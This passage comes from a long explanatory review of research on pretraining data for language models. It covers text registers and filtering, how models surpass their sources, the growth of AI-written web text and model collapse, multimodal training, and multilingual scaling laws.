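| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertising and commercial pages | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Unselected web text beat every register except the hybrid. The best combination did better still because its parts had different strengths. The model trained on instructions was among the best at everyday physical reasoning and at completing sentences, but among the worst at general knowledge. The model trained on informational text did best on science exams. The one trained on opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, did well on questions about social situations and common sense. Adding opinion to the other three raised the average score by about a point.

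News did surprisingly badly. It helped on MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects including politics and business, but the model trained on it was weak on the other benchmarks. Lyrics came last, which is unsurprising because none of the benchmarks tested songwriting, and a different set of tests would produce a different ranking.

Adding forum discussion to the five-part mixture lowered the average from 47.2% to 46.4%. Every model saw 100 billion tokens, so more forum text meant less of everything else, and the drop does not prove that forum text does harm. Myntti and colleagues write that all their combinations beat all the individual registers, but in their figures the hybrid alone narrowly beat this six-part mixture. Most of the differences near the top are under one percentage point, and each score comes from a single trained model, so they are weak evidence for any exact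 mixture.

### Variety and selection

Developers now search more systematically for good proportions. In 2025, for example, the Allen Institute used trials on very small models to choose the mixture for Dolma 3. That mixture still slightly reduced performance on some test tasks, so even a mixture chosen for its average performance involves trade-offs between abilities.

Narrower filters have also worked. FineWeb-Edu, which Hugging Face released in 2024, keeps only web pages that a classifier rates as educational. Models trained on it beat models trained on all of FineWeb on tests of school and university knowledge. The hybrid register in the experiment by Myntti and colleagues is similar, since its pages both inform and instruct. Training on that register alone gave better results than training on unselected text.

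These results are compatible with the value of variety because a filter can narrow a corpus's style without narrowing its range of subjects. The Allen Institute sorted pages by topic and then chose the better ones within each, so its corpus still covers sport and cookery as well as physics. Filtering the whole web at once does less to preserve this range of subjects. The classifier that Longpre and colleagues used gave low scores to medical papers, academic papers and code, so filtering strictly by its scores could remove much of the specialised text that a model needs.

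The choice of tests also favours educational text. Most of these benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, and a page that explains photosynthesis resembles the answer to one. They barely test whether a model can follow a quarrel in a forum or continue a short story. Filtering for educational text may therefore weaken abilities that the model's developers never measured.

### How can a model outperform its sources?

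Variety can help even when every source covers the same subject. If several people answer a question and make different mistakes, their combined answer can be better than any individual's. *Transcendence* uses its title to mean that a model scores higher than any of the experts who produced its training data.

Suppose that each author in a corpus gets 30% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority of three authors is wrong when exactly two are wrong or all three are:

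3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%.

If eleven authors are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of at least six will be wrong about 8% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be wrong 30% of the time, however many authors there are.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all the authors share a misconception that makes them wrong on 10% of questions, and independent errors on the rest bring each author's total to 30%. A majority of eleven authors is then wrong on about 12% of questions, and adding more authors cannot bring this below 10%.

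A model benefits from a variety of sources only if it is sampled at a low temperature. At the ordinary setting, it gives each answer about as often as the people who wrote its training data did, so if they are wrong 30% of the time, it is too. More generally, its expected score is the average of the writers' scores, which cannot exceed the best writer's score. A low temperature makes the model choose the answer that most writers gave.

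To test this, the team trained transformers with 50 million parameters on the move records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. The team then rated each model over 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models reached about 1500, well above any player in their training data. At the ordinary temperature, they did not surpass those players.

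Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In the games of the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would happen if weak players usually choose reasonable moves and blunder at different moments, because the majority would then avoid a blunder that only a few of them would make.

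The third model did not surpass its 1500-rated sources. One proposed reason is that their play varied too little, since the players in that dataset chose from a narrower range of moves in positions common enough to compare. But three datasets are limited evidence for this explanation. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so that rating may be the limit for such a small network.

Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading test, but that experiment did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. *Transcendence* claims only that models can filter out errors this way, not that they can find solutions beyond any human expert.

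In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this filtering skill denoising and distinguish it from two other ways a model can surpass its sources. They built a large network of invented facts and generated paragraphs from simulated experts who each knew part of it. Because the names were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers earlier.

In the denoising experiment, 100 experts each knew a random fifth of the facts and were wrong about the rest. A model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a low temperature, but its accuracy at the ordinary temperature stayed close to the experts' 20%. The low temperature helps because about 20 experts give the correct answer to a typical question, while the wrong answers of the other 80 are scattered across many alternatives.

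Skill selection works when experts know different subjects and mostly write about what they know. A lawyer writes more about law than a cryptographer does, so the lawyer's answers dominate the legal text in the corpus, even if everyone else shares the same legal misconception. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can beat both only if the average over the test questions of

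(score of a − score of b) × (share of a − share of b)

is positive. The share is the probability that text about a question comes from that expert. In other words, the expert who knows more about a question must also tend to write more about it. In their experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, yet a model trained on enough experts reached almost perfect accuracy when they kept to their own subjects.

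The web does not always meet this condition. A supplement seller may publish far more about vitamin doses than a doctor does. More text on the subject then makes the model worse, unless the model can recognise the seller's pages and treat them as a separate source.

Skill generalisation, which means combining facts that no single expert knows together, was much harder. If one expert knows who designed a bridge and another knows where that designer was born, the model could work out where the bridge's designer was born. A one-billion-parameter model answered 34% of such questions correctly, while a simple shortcut based on word associations would have answered 20%. Stating the individual facts in more varied wording raised the figure to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because the model could then recall one fact at a time.

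Each of the three routes depends on a different kind of variety: independent mistakes, different areas of knowledge, or different ways of wording and combining facts. The experiments used simulated experts and tidy sentences, so they show what is possible, but not how often it happens in models trained on the web. Krestnikov's mathematics experiment is a reason for caution, because truth had little or no advantage there, even over random errors.

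### What happens as AI-written text spreads?

Thousands of websites can now publish text from the same few models. The sites look like separate sources, but if one of those models gets a fact wrong, every site that uses it may publish the same error.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls and used crawls from before ChatGPT to estimate how often its detectors wrongly flag human writing. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These rates imply a share of about 11% in January 2025, just after the last crawls in Dolma 3.

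The increase is concentrated in particular parts of the web. The estimate is 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It is 29.5% for .com sites and about 6% for .edu and .gov sites. It is 27.5% for the small business, local and personal sites that few others link to, and 11.6% for the most heavily linked sites.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* In their sample of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Both teams used the same archive and the same main detector, so the gap must come largely from their methods. The higher estimate corrects for AI text that the detector misses and excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters, while the lower one is the share of pages that the detector flagged. It is unclear how much each difference contributes.

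Both figures cover old and new pages together, and the share among new pages is higher. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since the release of ChatGPT. This figure is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as the Pew Research Center acknowledges, those pages are not a random subset of the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive's record of when pages first appeared, and similarly estimated that about 35% of new English-language websites by mid-2025 were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

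The average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI-written pages than among human-written pages, although it was low in both groups. Months with more AI text did not have significantly more factual errors or a more uniform writing style. With only 33 months of data, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

AI-written pages can make the majority less accurate even if they are no less accurate than human ones. In the earlier example, eleven authors were each wrong 30% of the time, and the majority was wrong about 8% of the time. If three copies of one model that is also wrong 30% of the time replace three of those authors, the majority's error rate rises to about 14%. This is because the copies are all wrong at once, and then only three of the eight remaining humans have to be wrong for the majority to fail. With five copies, the error rate rises to 27%.

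This example assumes that all the copies give the same answer. Different models, different prompts and human editing would make the effect smaller. But there is evidence that AI-written text shares habits across languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and compared the model's endings with the real ones. The model overused verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages.

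Juzek then counted how often each language's 20 most overused words appeared in later news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, the words became more frequent in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while that of a comparison set of words fell by 4.5%. The increase was 71% in German, but in Persian and Japanese the words became about 30% rarer. The collection of news sites also changed over time, and Juzek could not correct for that, so the study does not prove that AI caused the shift.

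The overlap between models from different companies varied. GPT's preferences correlated at 0.85 with those of Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only at 0.46 with those of Google's Gemini. A web written by several companies' models would therefore keep some variety, at least in vocabulary. The study did not measure shared factual errors, which are a much more serious problem than shared vocabulary.

### Does training on AI-written text make models collapse?

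Model collapse, a more drastic prediction, is the gradual degradation of models trained repeatedly on their own output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. If one document in a thousand mentions a fact, a random sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, a model trained on that sample cannot learn the fact, and neither can any later model trained only on the first one's output.

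Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), they showed that repeated training on synthetic data alone eventually and inevitably degrades a model. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches the same conclusion through statistical analysis, and finds that including enough real data in every round prevents collapse.

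The outcome depends on whether synthetic text replaces human text or joins it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two in linear regression, a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Let E be the error of the first model, trained on human data. If each new model learns only from the output of the one before, the error after n models is n × E. If the developers keep all the earlier data and add each new batch to it, the error is at most

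E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. After ten models, replacement has multiplied the error by 10 and accumulation by about 1.55. The original human data keeps anchoring the estimate, and each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total. Generating ever larger amounts of synthetic data without keeping the human data only slows the growth of the error. The paper's experiments showed the same contrast between replacing and accumulating.

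The web is closer to the second case, because new pages mostly join the old ones. Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. *Position* (2025) quotes an opposing view that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* counts a model as collapsed only if its error grows without limit. A model whose error settles at 1.64 times the original has not collapsed by that definition, though a developer would still notice the damage.

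The amount of human text needed also depends on the goal. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* finds that later models stay close to the first one only if the amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. This is much stricter than the condition for avoiding total collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies the more realistic case in which new human data arrives in every round. Mixing in synthetic data can work in this case, but performance declines once the amount of synthetic data passes a critical threshold.

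These results can't be used to set a safe percentage of model-generated text for the web, because they describe simplified models that learn from unselected output. In practice, people choose and edit at least some of what they publish, and developers filter it again. Dolezal and colleagues point out that it is also unknown whether the damage occurs only when a model learns from the output of its own predecessors, or also when it learns from a mixture of different companies' models.

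Developers can keep using the human text they already have, because Common Crawl has archived the web since 2008. No comparable collection of human text exists for events after 2022. Government and university sites have the least AI-written text, so a developer who relied on them for recent material would get a higher proportion of human writing, but from a much narrower range of authors.

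## Do images and video help or hinder a model's learning from text?

Fresh human writing is getting harder to find, but the web holds a vast amount of video that developers have barely used. Training one model on text and pictures together might add to what it learns from text, or the pictures might take up capacity that the text needs. In recent experiments, combined training has made models only slightly worse at text, and captions seem to cause more of that loss than the pictures do. Models trained on images also tend to do better on spatial puzzles stated entirely in words.

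### How one network takes in text and pictures

A transformer works on lists of numbers, so it can process anything that software can turn into such lists. Each text token has its own list. For an image, the software cuts it into a grid of small squares and produces one list per square, called a visual token. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) represented each image as a 16 × 16 grid, or 256 visual tokens. They took one frame per second from videos and treated each frame as an image. Markers show where each image begins and ends, so a single sequence can contain both text and images.

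The network learns from text by predicting the next token. To learn from images, it receives visual tokens mixed with random noise and predicts how to remove the noise. Tong and colleagues added the two losses, giving the image loss three times the weight of the text loss. Both losses adjust the same parameters, so training on one medium can help or harm learning from the other. Some other projects compute a loss only on words and use images only as context for the surrounding text.

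### Adding vision later or training on everything from the start

Most developers start with a trained language model, attach a vision encoder (a separate network that turns images into visual tokens), and continue training on images with text. This reuses expensive earlier work but can damage the model's command of text. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that Basque language models scored lower on text-only tests after this process. Mixing text-only examples into the later training reduced the drop, though it remained considerable. At least part of the damage therefore came from a shortage of text-only examples rather than from the images themselves.

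According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), models trained only on text learn a good deal that is useful for vision. Code, mathematics and academic writing build reasoning skills that carry over to images. Descriptions of the visible world help a lot at first, but adding more soon makes little difference. If such a model is later trained on photographs and answers a question about one correctly, it is hard to tell how much the training photographs contributed.

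"Native" training avoids both problems by starting from random parameters and using all the media from the beginning. Researchers can then train a second model on the text alone and attribute the difference to the added data. The experiments by Tong and colleagues come close to this, although their usual vision encoder had already learned from images paired with text. They also tested a version that took in raw pixels instead, and it predicted text slightly better than any version with an encoder.

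### Why did captions do more harm than video?

For their main comparison, Tong and colleagues trained a baseline on 520 billion tokens of web text from DCLM. They trained three other models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material each. One received raw video without words, another received images with web captions, and the third received a blend of video, captioned images and recordings labelled with actions.

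On unseen web text, the model trained with video matched or slightly beat the text-only baseline, the blend was only slightly worse than the baseline, and the model trained with captioned images had the worst perplexity of the four. On "Notes", an in-house collection that differs more from the training text, all three mixtures did a little worse than the baseline, in the same order. The added media may therefore slightly weaken a model's handling of unfamiliar writing.

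Each mixture contained twice as many tokens as the baseline and so needed roughly twice the computation. The experiment shows that a model can train on a great deal of video with little loss of performance on text, but not that video is a better use of the extra computation than more text.

Tong and colleagues suspected that the captions did the harm because they differ from ordinary prose. They took 100,000 samples from each source and used a language model to turn each sample into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then averaged the lists for each source and measured how far each average was from the web-text average by cosine distance, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction.

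| Source of captions | Distance from web text |
|---|---|
| Web captions (MetaCLIP) | 0.196 |
| Shutterstock, a stock-photo library | 0.215 |
| Machine-written captions for the MetaCLIP images | 0.286 |

Text prediction was worse with the more distant captions, especially on Notes. But a correlation across three sources is weak evidence, because the captions also differ in length, style and subject. Better evidence comes from video, which adds no prose of a different kind and did no harm on web text. A model can presumably tell a caption from an article, but it has to store the patterns of both in the same parameters, as it does with different languages.

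Text helped the model with images, and the benefit in the other direction was less clear. Adding text to a fixed quantity of images consistently improved the images the model generated. The model also answered questions about images better after training on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, captioned images or even silent, unlabelled video than after training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

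### Where image–text data comes from

Web captions often come from alt-text, the short description in a page's code for people who cannot see the image. Any caption records only some of what a picture shows. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. Two photographs of small birds on branches have almost interchangeable captions, with a similarity of 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical, but the pictures themselves are unrelated according to a vision model (−0.06). Two photographs of street scenes are very similar (0.96) but have quite different captions (0.44).

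The best training images and captions depend on the task. Tong and colleagues found that machine-written captions improved answers to questions about images, even though these captions least resembled ordinary prose, and that stock photographs improved image generation. They combined most of these advantages by using web captions to train the model to describe images and stock photographs to train it to generate them.

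Another source is interleaved web pages, which keep their pictures among the paragraphs, so the text is an ordinary article or set of instructions rather than a caption. If captions are harmful because they are unlike ordinary prose, interleaved pages should do less damage. Tong and colleagues left these pages out of their experiments, so they could not test this.

A developer can also skip text extraction and train on pictures of whole pages. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) found that page images consistently gave better results than text extracted from the same documents, across several models and benchmarks. Extraction loses figures and layout and damages formulas, so the advantage may come partly from avoiding these problems. If so, it would be largest for scientific papers and small for plain blog posts.

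### Why vision needs more data

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Let C be the computation, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of tokens. Tong and colleagues fitted the rules

N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, where a + b = 1.

For text, the exponents were 0.47 for model size (a) and 0.53 for data (b), so the two should grow at similar rates. For images, a was 0.37 and b was 0.63. With 100 times the computation, a text model should become about 9 times larger and train on about 11 times as many tokens, while an image model should become 5 or 6 times larger and train on 18 times as many.

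A single network has only one size, so it cannot follow both rules. The team estimates that a model with 100 billion parameters would need 14 times as much image data relative to text as a model with one billion, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models the team trained.

Separate sub-networks reduce the conflict between text and images. Each layer of a transformer first combines information across tokens, then passes each token individually through a feed-forward network. When Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate feed-forward networks, perplexity on text fell from 15.93 to 15.13 and a score for image generation rose from 0.45 to 0.47.

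A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with many small ones, the experts, and a learned router sends each token to a few of them. In the same series of tests, changing the vision encoder had already brought perplexity to 15.06, and adding the mixture of experts lowered it to 12.49. No rule assigned experts to particular media, but most came to specialise in text, and those that handled images or both media were more common in the later layers. The data exponents also moved closer together, to 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images.

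Part of this improvement probably comes from using a mixture of experts at all, rather than from separating the media. Such a model has many more parameters in total, although it uses only a few of them for each token, and the design also helps models trained on text alone. When the team compared expert models at the largest budget, the one trained on both media had a perplexity of 12.3 on web text, against 12.0 for the text-only one (lower is better). Without experts, the model trained on both was slightly better, at 13.3 against 13.6. In neither design did training on both media make perplexity on web text much worse.

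### How much does text lose?

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, estimates how much more computation a model trained with images needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. The researchers trained models of six sizes, using between 71 million and 3 billion parameters per token. All were trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also received up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and pages that mix text and images. The table shows these estimates, along with test scores for the largest models.

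| Multimodal tokens added | Extra computation to match text-only loss | Average on 16 text tests | Spatial reasoning in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| 25 billion | 4.7% | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| 50 billion | 9.8% | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| 75 billion | 16.9% | 46.0 | 41.4 |

Adding these tokens to the full text budget raises total computation by 10%, 20% and 30%, which in each case is more than the estimated increase needed to offset the loss in text prediction. A developer with enough computing power for the extra training can therefore add them without making the model worse at predicting text, although the best model size may change. If the training budget is fixed, the model predicts text slightly worse because images replace some of the text.

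This study gives less support to the idea that vision always needs more data. Its data exponent for text was about 0.35. For captioned images and interleaved pages, the exponent rose from 0.31 to 0.38 as their share of the mixture grew, ending only slightly above the figure for text. However, Wu and colleagues scored only the words that accompany images, while Tong and colleagues scored the prediction of the images themselves. Learning to predict an image may take more examples than learning to describe one.

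### Can pictures improve reasoning about words?

The last column of the table shows scores on SpatialEval, using only its written questions about mazes and maps. The largest model trained with images scored 41.4, over five points more than the text-only model. But the scores are unstable. The text-only model had scored 40.3 one checkpoint earlier, after 225 billion tokens. The model trained with images was also trained on 75 billion more tokens, including the captions and articles that came with the pictures, so the gain might have come from the extra text.

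The same team removed this uncertainty in October in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by training pairs of models on the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, the team replaced every visual token with an identical blank, which kept the sequences the same length.

The loss on ordinary text was nearly the same for both models. Across all the comparisons, the model with blanks was on average 0.006% better, and the gap never exceeded about 0.13% in either direction. The content of the images therefore did not interfere with learning from text. Whatever harm the July study measured must have come from something else, such as the captions or the computation used on image data. This agrees with Tong and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

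Images helped the models predict the accompanying words, and the benefit grew with scale. Removing the images raised the loss on those words by 3.35% at the smallest computing budget and by 8.09% at the largest. Wu and colleagues describe vision as an "anchor" because it gives the model something outside the text to use in predicting the text.

They then gave both models 15 spatial tests written entirely in words. At the largest size, the model that had seen images averaged 44.3% and the one with blanks 39.9%. Model size mattered far more, since the smallest models scored only about 15% with or without images. The advantage from images did not change steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million parameters and about 1.2 at 590 million and 874 million, and one of the six sizes showed no advantage.

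Images helped most with tasks that require keeping track of an arrangement. Averaged over the largest model's training, they added 5.2 points in planning, 3.0 in navigation and 2.9 in locating objects, but less than one point in geometry, everyday physics or judging the relations between objects. In Blocksworld, where the model has to list the moves that build a given tower, it scored 27.6% when trained with images and 21.0% without them. The model trained on images stopped short of the goal less often, but it attempted more illegal moves, such as picking up a block with another on top of it. It seems to have been better at working out where the blocks should end up than at following the rules for moving them.

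This is the best evidence so far that pictures can improve a text-only skill, because the training text was identical. But the team trained only one pair of models at each size, and the advantage varied so much that the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### Do different media lead to the same internal representations?

One explanation for this transfer is that networks learn much the same thing from text and images. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, whatever medium they learned from. If this were fully true, the choice of medium would hardly matter, and text alone might be enough.

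*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision models and language models trained separately represent much of a scene's meaning in similar ways, and that this similarity reflects human preferences about which image best fits a caption. The original evidence that such models are converging came from a test on 1,024 captioned images. For each image, a vision model finds the ten most similar images, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the image's own caption. The score is the share of items that appear in both lists.

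Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far larger collections. With 1,024 pairs, the score was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, it fell to 0.008. Two vision models compared with each other, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

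The reason is that a small collection contains few possible neighbours. If it has only a handful of cars, both models will place them nearest to any given car. If it has thousands, the nearest neighbours in the vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in the language model may be captions naming the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the team compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The representations learned from images and text therefore share broad categories but differ in how the details are organised.

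*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found another weakness in the earlier evidence. Larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because they use longer lists of numbers to represent each item and partly because researchers compare more pairs of layers and report the best match. The team estimated this effect by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images. After correction, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues point out that in a collection of about a thousand items, ten neighbours are 1% of the total, so even this agreement is about broad categories.

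The trend also does not clearly continue in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones with better scores in reasoning and general knowledge no longer agreed more closely with vision models. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language prediction and common sense.

The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from an experiment that changes a model's output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) calculated the change in a model's internal activity that most increases its probability of producing a given word, and repeated this for thousands of words. The researchers then looked for a rotation that aligned one model's set of changes with another's. Using a rotation fitted on 1,446 words, they transferred the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model to a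 model that reads images. The second model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog.

That second model had learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow also used image classifiers trained without any text. A rotation fitted on some of the classifiers' categories also worked on categories not used to fit it, in both directions. This is hard to explain unless the two kinds of model arrange objects in a similar way. It does not contradict Koepke and colleagues, who also found agreement on categories as broad as "elephant" and "dog". People also defined the classifiers' categories, choosing distinctions that already have names.

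Gideoni and colleagues argue that the remaining mismatch lies in the data and will not disappear with scale. They found that the gap between a vision model and a language model was about three times the gap between two models of the same medium. Language models also handled analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" much better than vision models given photographs of the same things, since a country is hard to photograph. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between vision and language models rose as captions became more detailed, but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

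The mismatch matters in practice when developers add vision to a trained language model. Gideoni and colleagues found that the combined model can fail to recognise something its vision encoder and language model had both already learned, if the images and text used to connect the two never included it.

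## What happens when many languages share one model?

A model that has learned Spanish may pick up Portuguese faster, because the two languages share much of their grammar and vocabulary. Researchers call this transfer. Training on one language can also make a model worse at another, usually because both compete for the same parameters, and this is called interference. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues introduced the term "curse of multilinguality" for the decline in a model's performance on each language as developers add more languages without making the model larger. The first few additions tend to help, especially for languages with little text, and the losses come later.

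*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) measured all three effects in 774 training runs, which made it the largest study of its kind at the time. The researchers trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on MADLAD-400, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages, and tested them on 48 of those languages.

### How much is text in another language worth?

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The one in *ATLAS* has the usual form,

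loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the corpus became. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs. The new part is D, the effective amount of data for one target language:

D = S(target) + Σᵢ τᵢ S(languageᵢ) + τₒ S(all other text).

The target language's own tokens have a weight of 1. The middle term covers three other languages, each with its own fitted weight τᵢ. If the weight for Spanish were 0.2, five Spanish tokens would be worth one token of the target language. The law worked best with the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target in the training mixtures, though the team first considered choosing the three most helpful ones. All remaining text shares a single weight, τₒ.

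The function S accounts for repetition. If a language has U unique tokens and the model trains on T tokens of it, then S = T as long as T is no larger than U. Beyond that,

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(T/U − 1)))/λ],

so each further pass over the same text adds less. With λ at 0.5, for example, the second pass would be worth 79% of the first and the fifth about 18%, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than three passes over fresh text. This matters a great deal for small languages. MADLAD-400 has 2.8 trillion unique tokens of English but only 770 million of Swahili, so a model that trained on 42 billion tokens of Swahili would read the whole collection about 55 times.

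The team tested the law on mixtures it had not used for fitting, scoring the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The full law scored 0.82, compared with 0.66 without separate weights for the three languages, so it matters which other languages are in a mixture as well as how much text they supply. On the largest models the law scored 0.89, while the older laws did worse than guessing the average.

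### Which languages help each other?

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on equal amounts of the target and another language until it reached the same loss. If the other language neither helps nor harms, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language. The transfer score, with tokens in billions, is

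(84 − tokens needed) / 42.

A bilingual model scores 0 if it needs 84 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. It scores +0.5 if it needs 63 billion, because it was trained on only 31.5 billion tokens of the target language and the other language made up for the rest.

Pairs of languages with different scripts averaged −0.39, and pairs with the same script averaged −0.23. By the formula, these scores correspond to about 100 billion and 94 billion tokens. A shared script reduces interference, but the average same-script pair still interferes. Belonging to the same language family also helped, though less. The team attributes the effect of script to shared tokens, since languages with the same script can have pieces of words in common.

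English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Closely related languages also helped each other, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (a correlation of −0.11). French and Spanish benefited each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian did not. English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, since it gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

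The published table covers 1,444 pairs, but most of its scores are estimates. The team trained bilingual models only for combinations of ten widely used languages, which gave 80 or 90 measured scores (the paper gives both figures). For the other pairs, they continued training an existing multilingual model on one language and recorded how its loss on the others changed. A statistical model then converted those changes into transfer scores, with an R² of 0.85 on measured pairs held out for checking. Hebrew, Urdu and Pashto were not among the ten, so their scores are less certain than those for French or Spanish. In larger models, the scores of pairs that interfered moved closer to zero.

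### How much does each extra language cost?

For the curse itself, the team trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with an equal share for each, and fitted a second law:

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ/Nᵅ + B × K^ψ/Dᵝ.

K is the number of languages, D is now the number of tokens in the target language, and L∞ plays the same role as E. The fitted φ is 0.11, and a positive φ means that a model needs more parameters to do equally well on more languages. The fitted ψ is −0.04, and a negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

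To cover four times as many languages without performing worse in any of them, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. For example, if a model with one billion parameters has learned ten languages from 100 billion tokens, a version for forty languages would need 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens, and the text per language would fall from 10 billion tokens to about 6.9 billion. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation. Four separate ten-language models would take four times as much, so by this estimate sharing saves very little computation in training, though the developer has one model to run instead of four. The estimate does not account for repeated text, so it is too optimistic for languages that do not have billions of tokens available.

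For most languages, it is better to start from a multilingual model than from scratch. Longpre and colleagues compared training from scratch in eight languages with further training of a model that had already learned from 420 languages. The multilingual model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text. Even Chinese has only 125 billion unique tokens in the MADLAD-400 dataset.

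### Can developers avoid the curse?

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse of multilinguality. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. English always supplied 40 billion, and between 25 and 400 other languages shared the rest. When those languages kept their natural proportions on the web, the loss on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 languages. Under a more even mixture, which gave the smaller languages a larger share, it rose slightly over the same range, from 2.675 to 2.707. Loss on the other languages also held steady under natural proportions, but rose by up to about 0.1 under the more even mixture.

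Much of the apparent conflict with *ATLAS* comes from different ways of adding languages. In natural proportions, the last few hundred languages bring so little text that they barely change the corpus. *ATLAS* uses equal shares, so each added language takes up as much of the corpus as French or Chinese. A developer who keeps natural proportions can therefore include 400 languages with almost no harm to the large ones, but the model then gets very little training on the small ones. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the losses to limited capacity and to noisy text from small languages, which does more harm when developers repeat it.

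The same team tested whether English crowds out other languages. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the loss on other languages began to rise once English made up more than about 40%. When the team instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, that loss hardly changed even when English reached 60% of the corpus, so English did harm mainly by replacing other text. Four schedules that introduced the languages in different orders ended with similar losses on the non-English languages.

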